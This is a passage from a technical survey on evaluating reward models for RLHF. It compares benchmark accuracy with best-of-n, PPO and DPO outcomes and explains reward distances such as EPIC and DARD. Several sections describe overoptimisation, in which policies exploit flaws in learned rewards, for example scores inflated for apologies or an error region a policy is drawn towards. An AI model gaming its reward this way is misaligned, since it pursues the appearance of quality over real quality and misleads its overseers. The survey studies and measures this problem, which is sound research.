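The link to reinforcement learning is weaker. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same language model against each of 17 reward models of their own. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 across nine tasks.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
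|---|---|---|---|
| Same family as the policy, matching prompts (9) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same family, deliberately poor (3) | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same family, trained on other prompts (2) | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from a different model (3) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores were also the best at selecting answers, but training the policy against them with PPO improved it by at most 2.3 points. These reward models were built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whereas the policy came from the Tulu family. Among the nine reward models in the top row, a 19-point gap in benchmark scores made almost no difference to the results after PPO.

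Across all 17 models, the correlation between the benchmark and the PPO results is about 0.72. Without the worst reward model, which scored 6.1, the correlation falls to about 0.21. The benchmark was therefore useful for identifying one very poor reward model but gave little help in choosing among the rest. Malik and colleagues reported results from the best intermediate checkpoint of each run, so these figures would not show any harm from training too long.

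They accept this limitation and regard a good benchmark score as necessary for successful RLHF but not sufficient. They advise teams to apply the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model. They found the same pattern on RewardBench, RM-Bench and other benchmarks, so the problem is not specific to theirs.

### Overoptimisation

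If a policy keeps training on a fixed reward model, the learned score usually keeps rising, but the true quality of the answers rises only for a while and then often falls. This is called overoptimisation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

Best-of-n selection can show the effect without any training. In the earlier example of 1,000 trajectories, where the learned reward puts the worst one at the top, selecting the best of n random trajectories gives these average true returns:

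| n | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true return | 501 | 798 | 927 | 940 | 896 | 368 |

In a test with 16 or 32 samples, the reward would appear to work very well. The fault shows only under stronger selection, when the worst trajectory is picked often enough to matter.

Studying overoptimisation requires a measure of true quality, and asking people to judge every answer is expensive. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a method by Gao and colleagues, who used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. The gold model labels the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, then scores the policies optimised against them. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more training data reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it. Because the method measures how well a small reward model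 imitates the gold model, it cannot detect faults that the two share.

### Testing the prediction with human votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge language models trained with the reward models. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. The first contains 16,038 human choices between answers from 20 language models, collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models. The second contains 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers that a program can check for correctness.

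To find out which scores predict success, they took nine popular reward models and did the following with each:

1. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. The reward model scored the answers. The top answer became the preferred one, and another, picked by random rank, became the rejected one.
3. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of pairs and does not generate new answers during training.
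4. They put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which models they were comparing.

The table shows the resulting Arena scores, which have margins of error of about ten points. The RewardBench scores come from the 2025 and 2026 comparisons mentioned above.

| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE, correctness | Arena score after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | – | 69 | 1216 |
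| Athene-RM-8B | – | 62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 87.6 | 60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.4 | 64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.8 | 61 | 1189 |
| No further training | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1 | 61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.2 | 61 | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models failed to improve the language model. Among the seven with a RewardBench score in the table, the correlation between that score and the Arena score is about −0.8. Frick and colleagues also found a negative correlation. They had chosen only strong models, whose RewardBench scores lie within a few points of one another, so the correlation does not mean that a high score does harm.

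Frick and colleagues report that simple accuracy on the human choices in PPE best predicted the Arena scores, with a correlation of 0.77. Measures that compared whole rankings of language models barely predicted them. A reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted its success better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a policy can exploit weakness in any area.

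These correlations should be treated with caution. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value between about 0.2 and 0.95, and the researchers chose it from dozens of combinations of measures and categories. The human choices in the benchmark also came from the same website as the final votes, which gave the benchmark an advantage it would not have for a team with other users. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one language model, and that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model than DPO does.

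### Reward models that differ only in their errors

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same comparisons, but reversed a different share of the labels for each to control how wrong it was. It then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, it measured the share of the possible improvement in the true reward that a policy achieved by optimising the copy. This is the rescaled score from the rollout method, with the starting policy in place of the random one.

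Accuracy on RewardBench prompts had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results. Wen and colleagues compared these results with a simple model in which the learned score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Under that assumption, half of any gain in the learned score is real at 75% accuracy, about nine-tenths at 90%, and only about a tenth at 60%. True quality would rise more slowly than the score but would never fall. It hardly fell in one of their experiments, but in another, which used a different reward model as the truth, it fell for almost every copy, even at similar accuracies, so the errors of real reward models are not just random noise.

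Wen and colleagues also found that using five answers per prompt in the test set instead of two raised the correlation with the PPO results from 0.64 to about 0.67, and to 0.69 with the best alternative measure. When they held the number of human comparisons constant, the extra answers still helped with best-of-n selection but gave no clear benefit for PPO. For PPO, the most useful items compared a very good answer with a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring answers.

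Other work also finds that benchmark and training results diverge. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) lists Kim and colleagues (2025), who studied overoptimisation, among those who attribute this to limitations of the reward models themselves.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identify a different problem. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the speed of training also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a policy gives each of four answers a quarter of the time, and two reward models score them as follows:

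| Answer | True quality | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.53 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.47 | 0.0 |
| Accuracy on the six pairs | | 100% | 83% |
| Variance of the scores | | 0.0005 | 0.145 |

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO change an answer's weight in proportion to its probability times the difference between its score and the average, which is 0.5 for both models. The weight of answer A therefore rises in proportion to 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.0075 under model X and 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 under model Y. Although Y swaps B and C, true quality at first rises about 12 times as fast under Y as under X. In best-of-four selection with all four answers available, the two models do equally well because both pick A.

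In this small example, multiplying X's scores by 17 would remove its disadvantage. Razin and colleagues therefore put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. If a model's scores still vary little, they must differ mainly between prompts, or between answers that the policy rarely gives. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to improve the policy, proportional to variance^(−1/3). If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the bound is ten times higher, however accurate the reward model is.

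The experiment tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with ArmoRM as the true reward. Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models. A sixth compressed the differences between the true scores without changing their order.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
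| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward improved true quality much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the learned rewards worked better than the true reward. Across the six reward models, the improvement in true quality after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 with accuracy on other answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative values depend partly on the compressed reward, which the researchers included to make their point.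 The researchers note that the relationship can change with the choice of reward models.

High variance does not make up for poor accuracy. In a further experiment with four published reward models, the one with the highest variance and the lowest accuracy produced the largest gain in learned score but not in true quality. The best reward model also changed from one language model to another, so a single leaderboard cannot show which is best for every policy. Accuracy still matters for longer training, because inaccurate reward models usually lead to overoptimisation sooner.

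*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues more generally that different errors affect training differently, so counting them all as equally harmful is too crude.

### Where the experiments disagree

| Study | Reward models | Policy and method | Measure of success | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Tulu 3 8B SFT, best of 16 | Seven standard tests | 0.87 |
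| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Tulu 3 8B SFT, PPO | Nine standard tests | 0.72, or 0.21 without the worst |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO | Human votes | 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, best-of-n | Another reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PPO | Another reward model | 0.61 |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | Pythia-2.8B, policy gradient | Another reward model | −0.28 to −0.51 |

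The optimization method explains part of the disagreement. Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. PPO also depends on how far apart the scores are, and it can train the policy to produce answers unlike any in the benchmark.

The relationship between the policy and the reward model also matters. Wen and colleagues built all their reward models from the language model they used as the policy, which ruled out the mismatch that made the highest-scoring reward models perform badly in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs. Frick and colleagues used reward models from several families, but their DPO training used only answers that the policy had written before training began.

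The studies also define success differently. Wen and colleagues measured accuracy and success against the same gold model, which makes a high correlation between the two more likely. Standard tests mostly measure whether answers are correct, whereas voters also respond to style. The correlation also depends heavily on the range of reward models compared, because almost any benchmark can separate a broken reward model from a good one.

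Newer benchmarks often report that they predict training results better than their predecessors, but they base this on little data. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models fit individual users' preferences, reports a rank correlation of 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two alternatives. These values are consistent with a ranking of only six models, so the differences could easily be due to chance. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling dialogues, reports a correlation of 0.70 with the results of best-of-n selection, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. It scored the selected answers by their similarity to a counsellor's reference answers, which is a weak test of good counselling. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) extends the approach to research reports.

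*R-Align* (2026) examines generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. On one test set, verdict accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the results of RLHF, while a score based on both the verdicts and the reasoning had a correlation of 0.95. The comparison included models trained with the paper's own method, so other teams need to confirm this result.

### What to report for a reward model

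An evaluation should report accuracy by category, with the number of items and the chance level for each, and point out the weakest category. It should also state which items were left out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, omitted the Ties category of RewardBench 2 and reserved another 500 items for development, so its average is not comparable with the leaderboard's. The evaluation should include a baseline that always prefers the longer answer, because people tend to favour long answers and reward models can learn the same bias.

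To produce a best-of-n curve, the team has the policy it plans to train write, say, 64 answers to each of several hundred prompts. For n = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, the team selects the answer with the highest learned score and measures its quality with a correctness check, human judgement or an unrelated reward model. It plots the results next to the quality of the best answer available. A curve that turns down is a clear warning, but one that keeps rising shows only that the reward model holds up under selection of that strength.

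**Spread of scores under the policy.** The same samples show whether training is likely to be slow. The measure is the variance of the scores within each prompt, averaged over the prompts, after the candidate reward models are put on a common scale. It is best reported with the accuracy on these answers, since a large spread is useful only if the reward model ranks them mostly correctly.

Evaluators should test the two or three best reward models by using each to train the intended policy with the intended algorithm, at least briefly. At each checkpoint, they should record the reward model's score, an independent measure of quality and the average answer length. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the optimised reward model's score and a held-out reward model's score as a measure of overoptimisation. Evaluators should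 report the final checkpoint as well as the best one, because a team without an independent measure would not know when to stop training.

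## Measuring the distance between two rewards directly: EPIC

If a program can query both the learned reward and the true one, an evaluator can compare them transition by transition without training a policy or using human choices. Gleave and colleagues designed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to do this. It is a distance that ignores positive scaling and potential shaping. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such distances as particularly suitable when a dataset with true rewards is available, because they avoid policy learning.

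### The procedure

1. Choose a coverage distribution D, which supplies the transitions for the comparison. Also choose a distribution D_S over states and a distribution D_A over actions, which supply the averages in the next step.
2. Canonicalise both rewards, which removes any potential shaping.
3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over D, and take the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

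The canonical form of a reward R is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')],

where S and S' are independent draws from D_S, and A is a draw from D_A. If R contains shaping with a potential Φ, every term in the formula contributes some of it. In the table, Φ̄ is the average potential under D_S.

| Term | Shaping it contributes | What it cancels |
|---|---|---|
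| R(s, a, s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | – |
| γR(s', A, S') | γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s') | The potential of the next state |
| −R(s, A, S') | Φ(s) − γΦ̄ | The potential of the current state |
| −γR(S, A, S') | γΦ̄ − γ²Φ̄ | The constants left by the two terms above |

The middle column adds up to zero. Pearson distance then removes differences in scale, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it does not change its correlation with another reward. The result is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. EPIC is a pseudometric, meaning that it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality but can be zero between two different rewards.

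EPIC's formula doesn't include the transition probabilities, so EPIC doesn't ignore next-state redistribution, and its averages include transitions that cannot happen in the training environment, such as stairs that lead straight to the office in the courier example. Gleave and colleagues did this deliberately, because a transition that is impossible in training may become possible in deployment. However, the distance then depends partly on the learned reward's values for transitions unlike any in its training data, which *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies as a source of error.

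### A worked example

For example, an environment might have two states, 1 and 2, a single action, γ = 0.5 and uniform distributions. The true reward R is 1 for arriving in state 2. Shaping it with Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 2 gives a second reward that looks quite different. A third reward is 1 for staying in the same state.

| Transition | R | R shaped | Canonical form of both | Staying put | Canonical form |
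|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 → 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 → 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Without canonicalisation, the correlation between R and its shaped version is 0.71, so their Pearson distance is 0.38. To canonicalise the shaped reward, first average it over the transitions that leave each state. The average is (0 + 2)/2 = 1 for state 1 and (−2 + 0)/2 = −1 for state 2, and the overall average is 0. For the transition from 2 to 1, the formula then gives

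−2 + 0.5 × 1 − (−1) − 0.5 × 0 = −0.5.

The other three transitions work the same way. For R, all the averages are 0.5, so canonicalisation subtracts 0.5 from every value. The two canonical forms are identical, so the EPIC distance is 0. The canonical form of the staying-put reward has a correlation of 0 with them, so that reward's distance from R is 0.71.

### Estimating the distance from samples

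In a small environment, a program can calculate all these averages exactly. For larger ones, Gleave and colleagues draw a batch of N_V transitions from D and a batch of N_M pairs (x, u), each a state and an action, from D_S and D_A. For every transition in the first batch, they calculate

C(R)(s, a, s') ≈ R(s, a, s') + (γ/N_M) Σ R(s', u, x) − (1/N_M) Σ R(s, u, x),

with both sums running over the second batch. They leave out the last term of the exact formula because it is the same for every transition and so cannot affect the correlation.

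The evaluator should use the same second batch for both rewards, because the shaping then cancels exactly (up to a constant) even if the batch is unrepresentative. Suppose the batch in the two-state example contains state 2 three times and state 1 once. The estimate for the shaped reward becomes (−0.75, 0.25, −0.75, 0.25), which still correlates perfectly with R, so the distance stays at 0. Sampling error does affect the distance between rewards that really differ, such as R and the staying-put reward, whose distance changes from 0.71 to 0.63.

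The method queries each reward about N_V × N_M times, which is 17 million queries for two batches of 4,096. This takes seconds for a small network, but would take almost two days for a large vision-language model that needed 10 milliseconds per query.

EPIC is easier to compute when each reward depends on a single state. If R depends only on the next state, its canonical form is R(s') minus a constant, and if it depends only on the current state, its canonical form is γR(s') minus a constant. In both cases, EPIC is the Pearson distance between the two rewards over the next states, so it doesn't require a second batch. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a version of this result for rewards that score how well an image matches a written goal. This simplification fails if either reward contains shaping, because shaping depends on two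 states.

*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses the simplified formula to score predictions of task progress and averages the distance over trajectories. However, a correlation within one trajectory ignores that trajectory's overall level. A model could give every step of a failed run 100 points more than any step of a successful one without changing the average distance.

### What the distance guarantees about regret

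Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret of a policy that is optimal for the learned reward. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the expected value difference between the true reward R and the learned reward R̂ satisfies

G(π\*(R)) − G(π\*(R̂)) ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ / (1 − γ) × EPIC(R, R̂),

where ‖R‖₂ is the true reward's root-mean-square size. K measures how well the coverage distribution covers the behaviour of the two optimal policies. At any time step, neither policy may produce a transition more than K times as often as that transition occurs in D. If every transition that the policies can produce makes up at least a share d of D, K is at most 1/d. If a policy uses a transition that D omits, no finite K exists and the theorem guarantees nothing.

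The factor of 16 comes from multiplying 2, 2 and 4:

- For a fixed policy, the returns under two rewards differ by at most K/(1 − γ) times the rewards' average absolute difference over D. The proof applies this to both optimal policies, which gives a factor of 2.
- EPIC is half the root-mean-square difference between the canonical rewards once each has a size of 1. That gives another 2.
- Undoing this rescaling adds a factor of 4, because a canonical reward can be up to four times as large as the original.

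The bound also holds for transition probabilities other than those of the training environment, with only K changing, because the distance doesn't depend on them. With continuous states and actions, the optimal policy may follow a path that has zero probability under D. For this case, Gleave and colleagues assume that rewards change smoothly and replace K with a measure of how far the policies' transitions are from those in D.

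The bound is usually too loose to give a useful numerical limit on regret. In a grid with nine squares, five actions and moves that never fail, K can be as high as 45 if D gives equal weight to all 45 combinations of square and action. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of root-mean-square size 1, the bound is then 16 × 45 × 100 = 72,000 times the distance. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, regret cannot exceed 200 anyway, so the bound adds information only for distances below 0.003. The closest learned reward in the PointMaze experiment below was at a distance of 0.026. The theorem does establish that regret goes to zero as the distance does, provided that the coverage is adequate.

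A large distance does not imply a large regret. Gleave and colleagues argue that no distance between rewards can give a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments. In their example, the environment moves the agent to a random state whatever it does. If rewards depend only on states, every policy has the same expected return, and regret is zero for any pair of rewards. The two-state example has only one action and therefore only one policy, so an agent trained on the staying-put reward also has zero regret, even though that reward is at a distance of 0.71 from the true one.

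Experiments also show large EPIC distances without regret. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) trained rewards on preference comparisons in a small room. After 400,000 training steps, the EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise, but new policies trained on the learned rewards did not get worse in the same way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) found that one method's EPIC result was inconsistent with those of competing methods, and attributed this to a limitation of the metric, which can separate rewards that lead to similar optimal policies.

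For a fixed environment, *STARC* (2023) constructs distances that have a lower bound. It also proves that EPIC can miss a complete reversal of the policy ordering.

### PointMass: a comparison with two other distances

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two baselines. Episode return correlation (ERC) compares the returns of whole episodes. Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) searches all the scaled and shaped versions of one reward for the version closest to a second reward. It then divides the remaining gap by the gap a zero reward would leave, so that the result doesn't depend on the second reward's scale. Searching over versions of both rewards would not help, because shrinking both towards zero makes any two rewards look identical.

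NPEC is not symmetric. Suppose an agent stays forever in one of two equally common states, so shaping has no effect if there is no discounting. Reward A is 0 in one state and 2 in the other, and reward B is 1 in both. Halving A to 0 and 1 brings it as close to B as scaling can, with an average gap of 0.5. The average gap between the zero reward and B is 1, so the distance from A to B is 0.5/1 = 0.5. In the other direction, no multiple of B has an average gap from A below 1, and the zero reward's gap from A is also 1, so the distance from B to A is 1/1 = 1.

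The researchers tested the metrics in PointMass, the task of moving a point along a line. They compared a sparse reward, which gives 1 close to the origin, with a dense reward that is a shaped version of it, so the correct distance is 0. EPIC gave a distance below 0.001, NPEC 0.58 and ERC 0.56. ERC failed because episodes start at random positions. NPEC has to train a neural network to find the best shaping, and the training stopped well short of it. On two simulated robots with more complex movements, NPEC often exceeded 1, its theoretical maximum.

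The methods also differ greatly in running time. The table gives the time each method took to make 25 comparisons among five PointMass rewards on one workstation, and the width of its widest 95% confidence interval.

| Method | Time | Widest interval |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, batches of 4,096, 3 seeds | 17 seconds | 0.023 |
| EPIC, batches of 32,768, 30 seeds | 1.9 hours | 0.006 |
| ERC | 23 minutes | 0.016 |
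| NPEC, 3 seeds | 8.3 hours | 0.316 |
| Training policies with PPO, 3 seeds | 4.1 hours | – |

The paper lists NPEC's running time as 31 hours in the text and 8.3 hours in the table, but NPEC is the slowest method either way. In most practical settings, the 17-second version of EPIC is precise enough, since useful and useless rewards usually differ by far more than 0.023.

ERC reflected direction better than EPIC on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71 between a reward for running and a reward for backflips, whatever the direction of each, while ERC gave lower distances when both rewards favoured the same direction.

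### PointMaze: does distance predict return?

A distance is useful if it predicts how well a policy trained on the reward will do. In the PointMaze experiment, Gleave and colleagues measured distances only in the original maze and compared them with the returns of newly trained policies, both in that maze and in the maze with the wall moved. The coverage came from the same three sources as for ERC: a random policy, an expert and a mixture of the two. The distances in the table are multiplied by 1,000, and "regression" is a network fitted directly to the true reward's values.

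| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, second maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preference comparisons | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
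| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Apart from Mirage, the two rewards close to the true one produced good policies in both mazes, and the two distant ones produced poor policies in both. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did well in the original maze, so judging the rewards by those policies would have hidden the problem that EPIC reveals. The researchers also measured the distance at many points during reward training, and it closely followed the regret of policies trained on the reward at each point.

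EPIC ranked the four learned rewards in the same order under all three coverage distributions. Measured by EPIC, the state-only AIRL reward was five to eight times as far from the true reward as the preference-based one under every distribution. Measured by NPEC, it was 96 times as far under random coverage but only twice as far under expert coverage.

This is good evidence that EPIC can separate usable rewards from unusable ones, but weak evidence that it can rank rewards of similar quality. There are only four learned rewards, and they fall into two well-separated pairs. Within the better pair, the reward with the larger EPIC distance led to the higher return in the second maze. The regression and preference methods also used training data from the coverage distribution, which probably lowered the distances of the rewards they learned.

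### Mirage: how coverage can hide a serious error

Gleave and colleagues built the Mirage reward to make their own method fail. It is too high near one spot behind the wall and correct everywhere else. Under random coverage, its distance from the true reward is 17 thousandths (95% interval 3.5 to 35), about half that of the best learned reward. The estimate is unstable because it depends on a few chance visits to that spot. Under expert coverage, the distance is 0.05 thousandths, the same as the estimated distance between the true reward and itself.

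The mixture gives 0.397, close to the result for the state-only AIRL reward. At each step, the mixture has a 5% chance of switching between expert and random actions, so its runs reach the area around the spot more often.

How much an error adds to the EPIC distance depends on how often the coverage distribution includes it. Suppose the canonical true reward has a standard deviation of 1, and the canonical learned reward is identical except in one region, where it is 5 too high. If the error is uncorrelated with the true reward, the distance is about 0.40 when the region makes up 5% of the coverage, 0.08 at 0.1% and 0.008 at 0.001%. In all three cases, an optimiser may steer the policy towards that region.

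These results are consistent with the regret bound. The optimal policy for Mirage spends much of its time near the spot, where the expert almost never goes. This makes K very large under expert coverage, so the bound is too loose to be useful even when the distance is tiny.

Broader coverage isn't always better. The researchers also tried four deliberately bad distributions: shuffled states, actions and next states from random runs; positions and speeds drawn independently from a bell curve; runs with the agent confined to a tiny square away from the goal; and runs from a policy that went to the wrong corner. Under all four, Mirage was within 0.05 of the true reward. In the tiny square, the regression reward, which was the best of the four learned rewards under normal coverage, also scored almost as badly as the worst.

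### Results since then

Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) used EPIC in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* to test a method for improving rewards from vision-language models. After fine-tuning, the distance from the true reward fell from 0.43 to 0.28 on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, and from 0.34 to 0.31 on a task where a robot arm reaches for a target. Policies also learned faster from the improved rewards. This agrees with the PointMaze result, although the researchers had first trained the models on the true reward to give them a usable starting point.

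In *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022) used EPIC to choose among many skills a robot had already practised, each with its own reward. For a new task, they chose the skill whose reward had the smallest EPIC distance from the task's reward, without trying any of the skills. On a pushing task, the chosen skill earned 80, compared with 75 for the best method that tried skills out and 52 for a random choice. On a reaching task, it earned 96, compared with 97 for a search that tried ten skills. They drew their samples uniformly from the robot's workspace, which seems to have been adequate for these tasks.

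*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a much less favourable result. It studies systems in which a language model writes a reward as program code, trains a policy on it and revises the code. These rewards do not come from human behaviour, but they raise the same question of whether a smaller EPIC distance predicts a better policy. The study measured the distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's own reward, for four systems with ten seeds each. The average distances were about 0.2 to 0.3 on ten robot manipulation tasks, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, and 0.3 to 0.45 on four simpler control tasks, compared with 0.74 for random rewards. The rewards were clearly related to the benchmark's, but closeness did not predict how well the trained policies scored. The rank correlation between distance and score was −0.08 on the manipulation tasks and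 0.08 on the others, whereas a useful predictor would have a strongly negative correlation.

The test differs from PointMaze in three ways that may explain this. The coverage came only from runs of a competent policy, and that kind of coverage missed the error in Mirage. The researchers measured only the best reward of each round, so there were few very bad rewards to detect. They trained policies with a fixed, modest budget, so a reward that was easier to learn from could score higher than one closer to the benchmark's own reward.

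The study also shows why a small distance from the benchmark's reward is not always desirable. In simulated humanoid tasks, nine policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, but the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. A learned reward at distance 0 from the benchmark's would encourage the same behaviour.

### Choosing the coverage distribution

The two-state example shows how strongly the result can depend on coverage. From state 2, staying put means arriving in state 2, but from state 1 it means not arriving there. Suppose a share p of the transitions in D start in state 1, with the next state chosen by a coin toss and D_S still uniform. The distance between the two rewards is then √p, which is 0.71 if both starting states are equally common, 0.1 if one transition in a hundred starts in state 1, and 0 if none do.

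Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. Leaving out transitions that cannot occur at deployment, such as teleportation, keeps K small and avoids wasting samples. A good starting point is their mixture of random and expert actions within the same episode. If the deployment environment differs from the training one, the evaluator should add transitions that only the new environment allows.

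As in tests on recorded behaviour, it helps to add runs to D from a policy trained, at least briefly, on the learned reward. The regret bound also requires D to cover the behaviour that is optimal for each of the two rewards. Expert data may entirely miss the behaviour that is optimal for the learned reward.

D_S and D_A should also be broad, so that no single transition strongly affects the canonical form. Suppose a learned reward is wrong by 1,000 on one transition. If D_S is uniform over 100 states and D_A over four actions, canonicalisation changes the reward on other transitions by at most about 2.5. If the wrong transition's action and next state each have probability one half instead, the change can be about 250. Gleave and colleagues took both distributions from the states and actions in D.

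The evaluator should report the distance under at least two coverage distributions, along with the distances of some random rewards for comparison. A large difference between the distances under these distributions is a warning, as the figures for Mirage show. If one of the canonical rewards is constant over D, for example because the true reward is nonzero only at the goal and no run reaches it, the correlation is undefined and the evaluator needs to change the coverage distribution.

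### Using a proxy when the true reward is expensive

Some true rewards are slow or costly to query, and EPIC needs a great many queries. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the makers of a benchmark pay this cost once. They would query the true reward R a limited number of times, fit a cheap proxy R_P to the answers and establish that its distance from R is at most ε. By the triangle inequality, any learned reward R̂ then satisfies

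EPIC(R̂, R) ≤ EPIC(R̂, R_P) + ε.

The same inequality gives a lower limit of EPIC(R̂, R_P) − ε. If ε is 0.05, a learned reward at 0.10 from the proxy is between 0.05 and 0.15 from the true reward, and one at 0.40 is between 0.35 and 0.45, so the first is certainly closer. A third reward, at 0.15 from the proxy, could be between 0.10 and 0.20 from the true reward, so the benchmark cannot establish whether it is better or worse than the first. The inequality applies only if all the distances use the same coverage and the same D_S and D_A.

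If the true reward exists only in people's heads, the proxy has to come from a large set of human data, and nobody can measure ε. The distance then shows how well a method reproduces the proxy, including any mistakes in it. Gleave and colleagues suggest that teams without a proxy compare learned rewards with one another and look for clusters. They reason that a result several methods agree on is more likely to be correct. This works best if the methods used different data, because rewards learned from the same comparisons may all rely on the same misleading feature and form a tight cluster around a wrong answer.

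## Distances for learned rewards and incomplete data: DARD and SRRD

The averages that EPIC uses to canonicalise a reward include impossible transitions, often more of them than possible ones. In a corridor of 100 rooms where a robot moves one room per step, 98% of the transitions in these averages are impossible, such as a jump from room 3 to room 80. A reward written as a formula has a definite value for such a jump, but a learned reward has an arbitrary one. If the evaluator has only a log of recorded rewards, the log contains no value for the jump.

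Two later distances keep the Pearson distance but change the canonical form to deal with this. The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) is for learned rewards that the evaluator can query anywhere, and the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) is for logged rewards with gaps.

### How DARD chooses next states

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* introduced DARD, which takes its next states from a transition model, a program that predicts where an action leads. The canonical form is

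C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')].

A is a random action, S' is a state the model predicts after s, and S'' is a state it predicts after s'. The table shows what each term contributes if R contains shaping with a potential Φ (averages over S' and S'' are implied).

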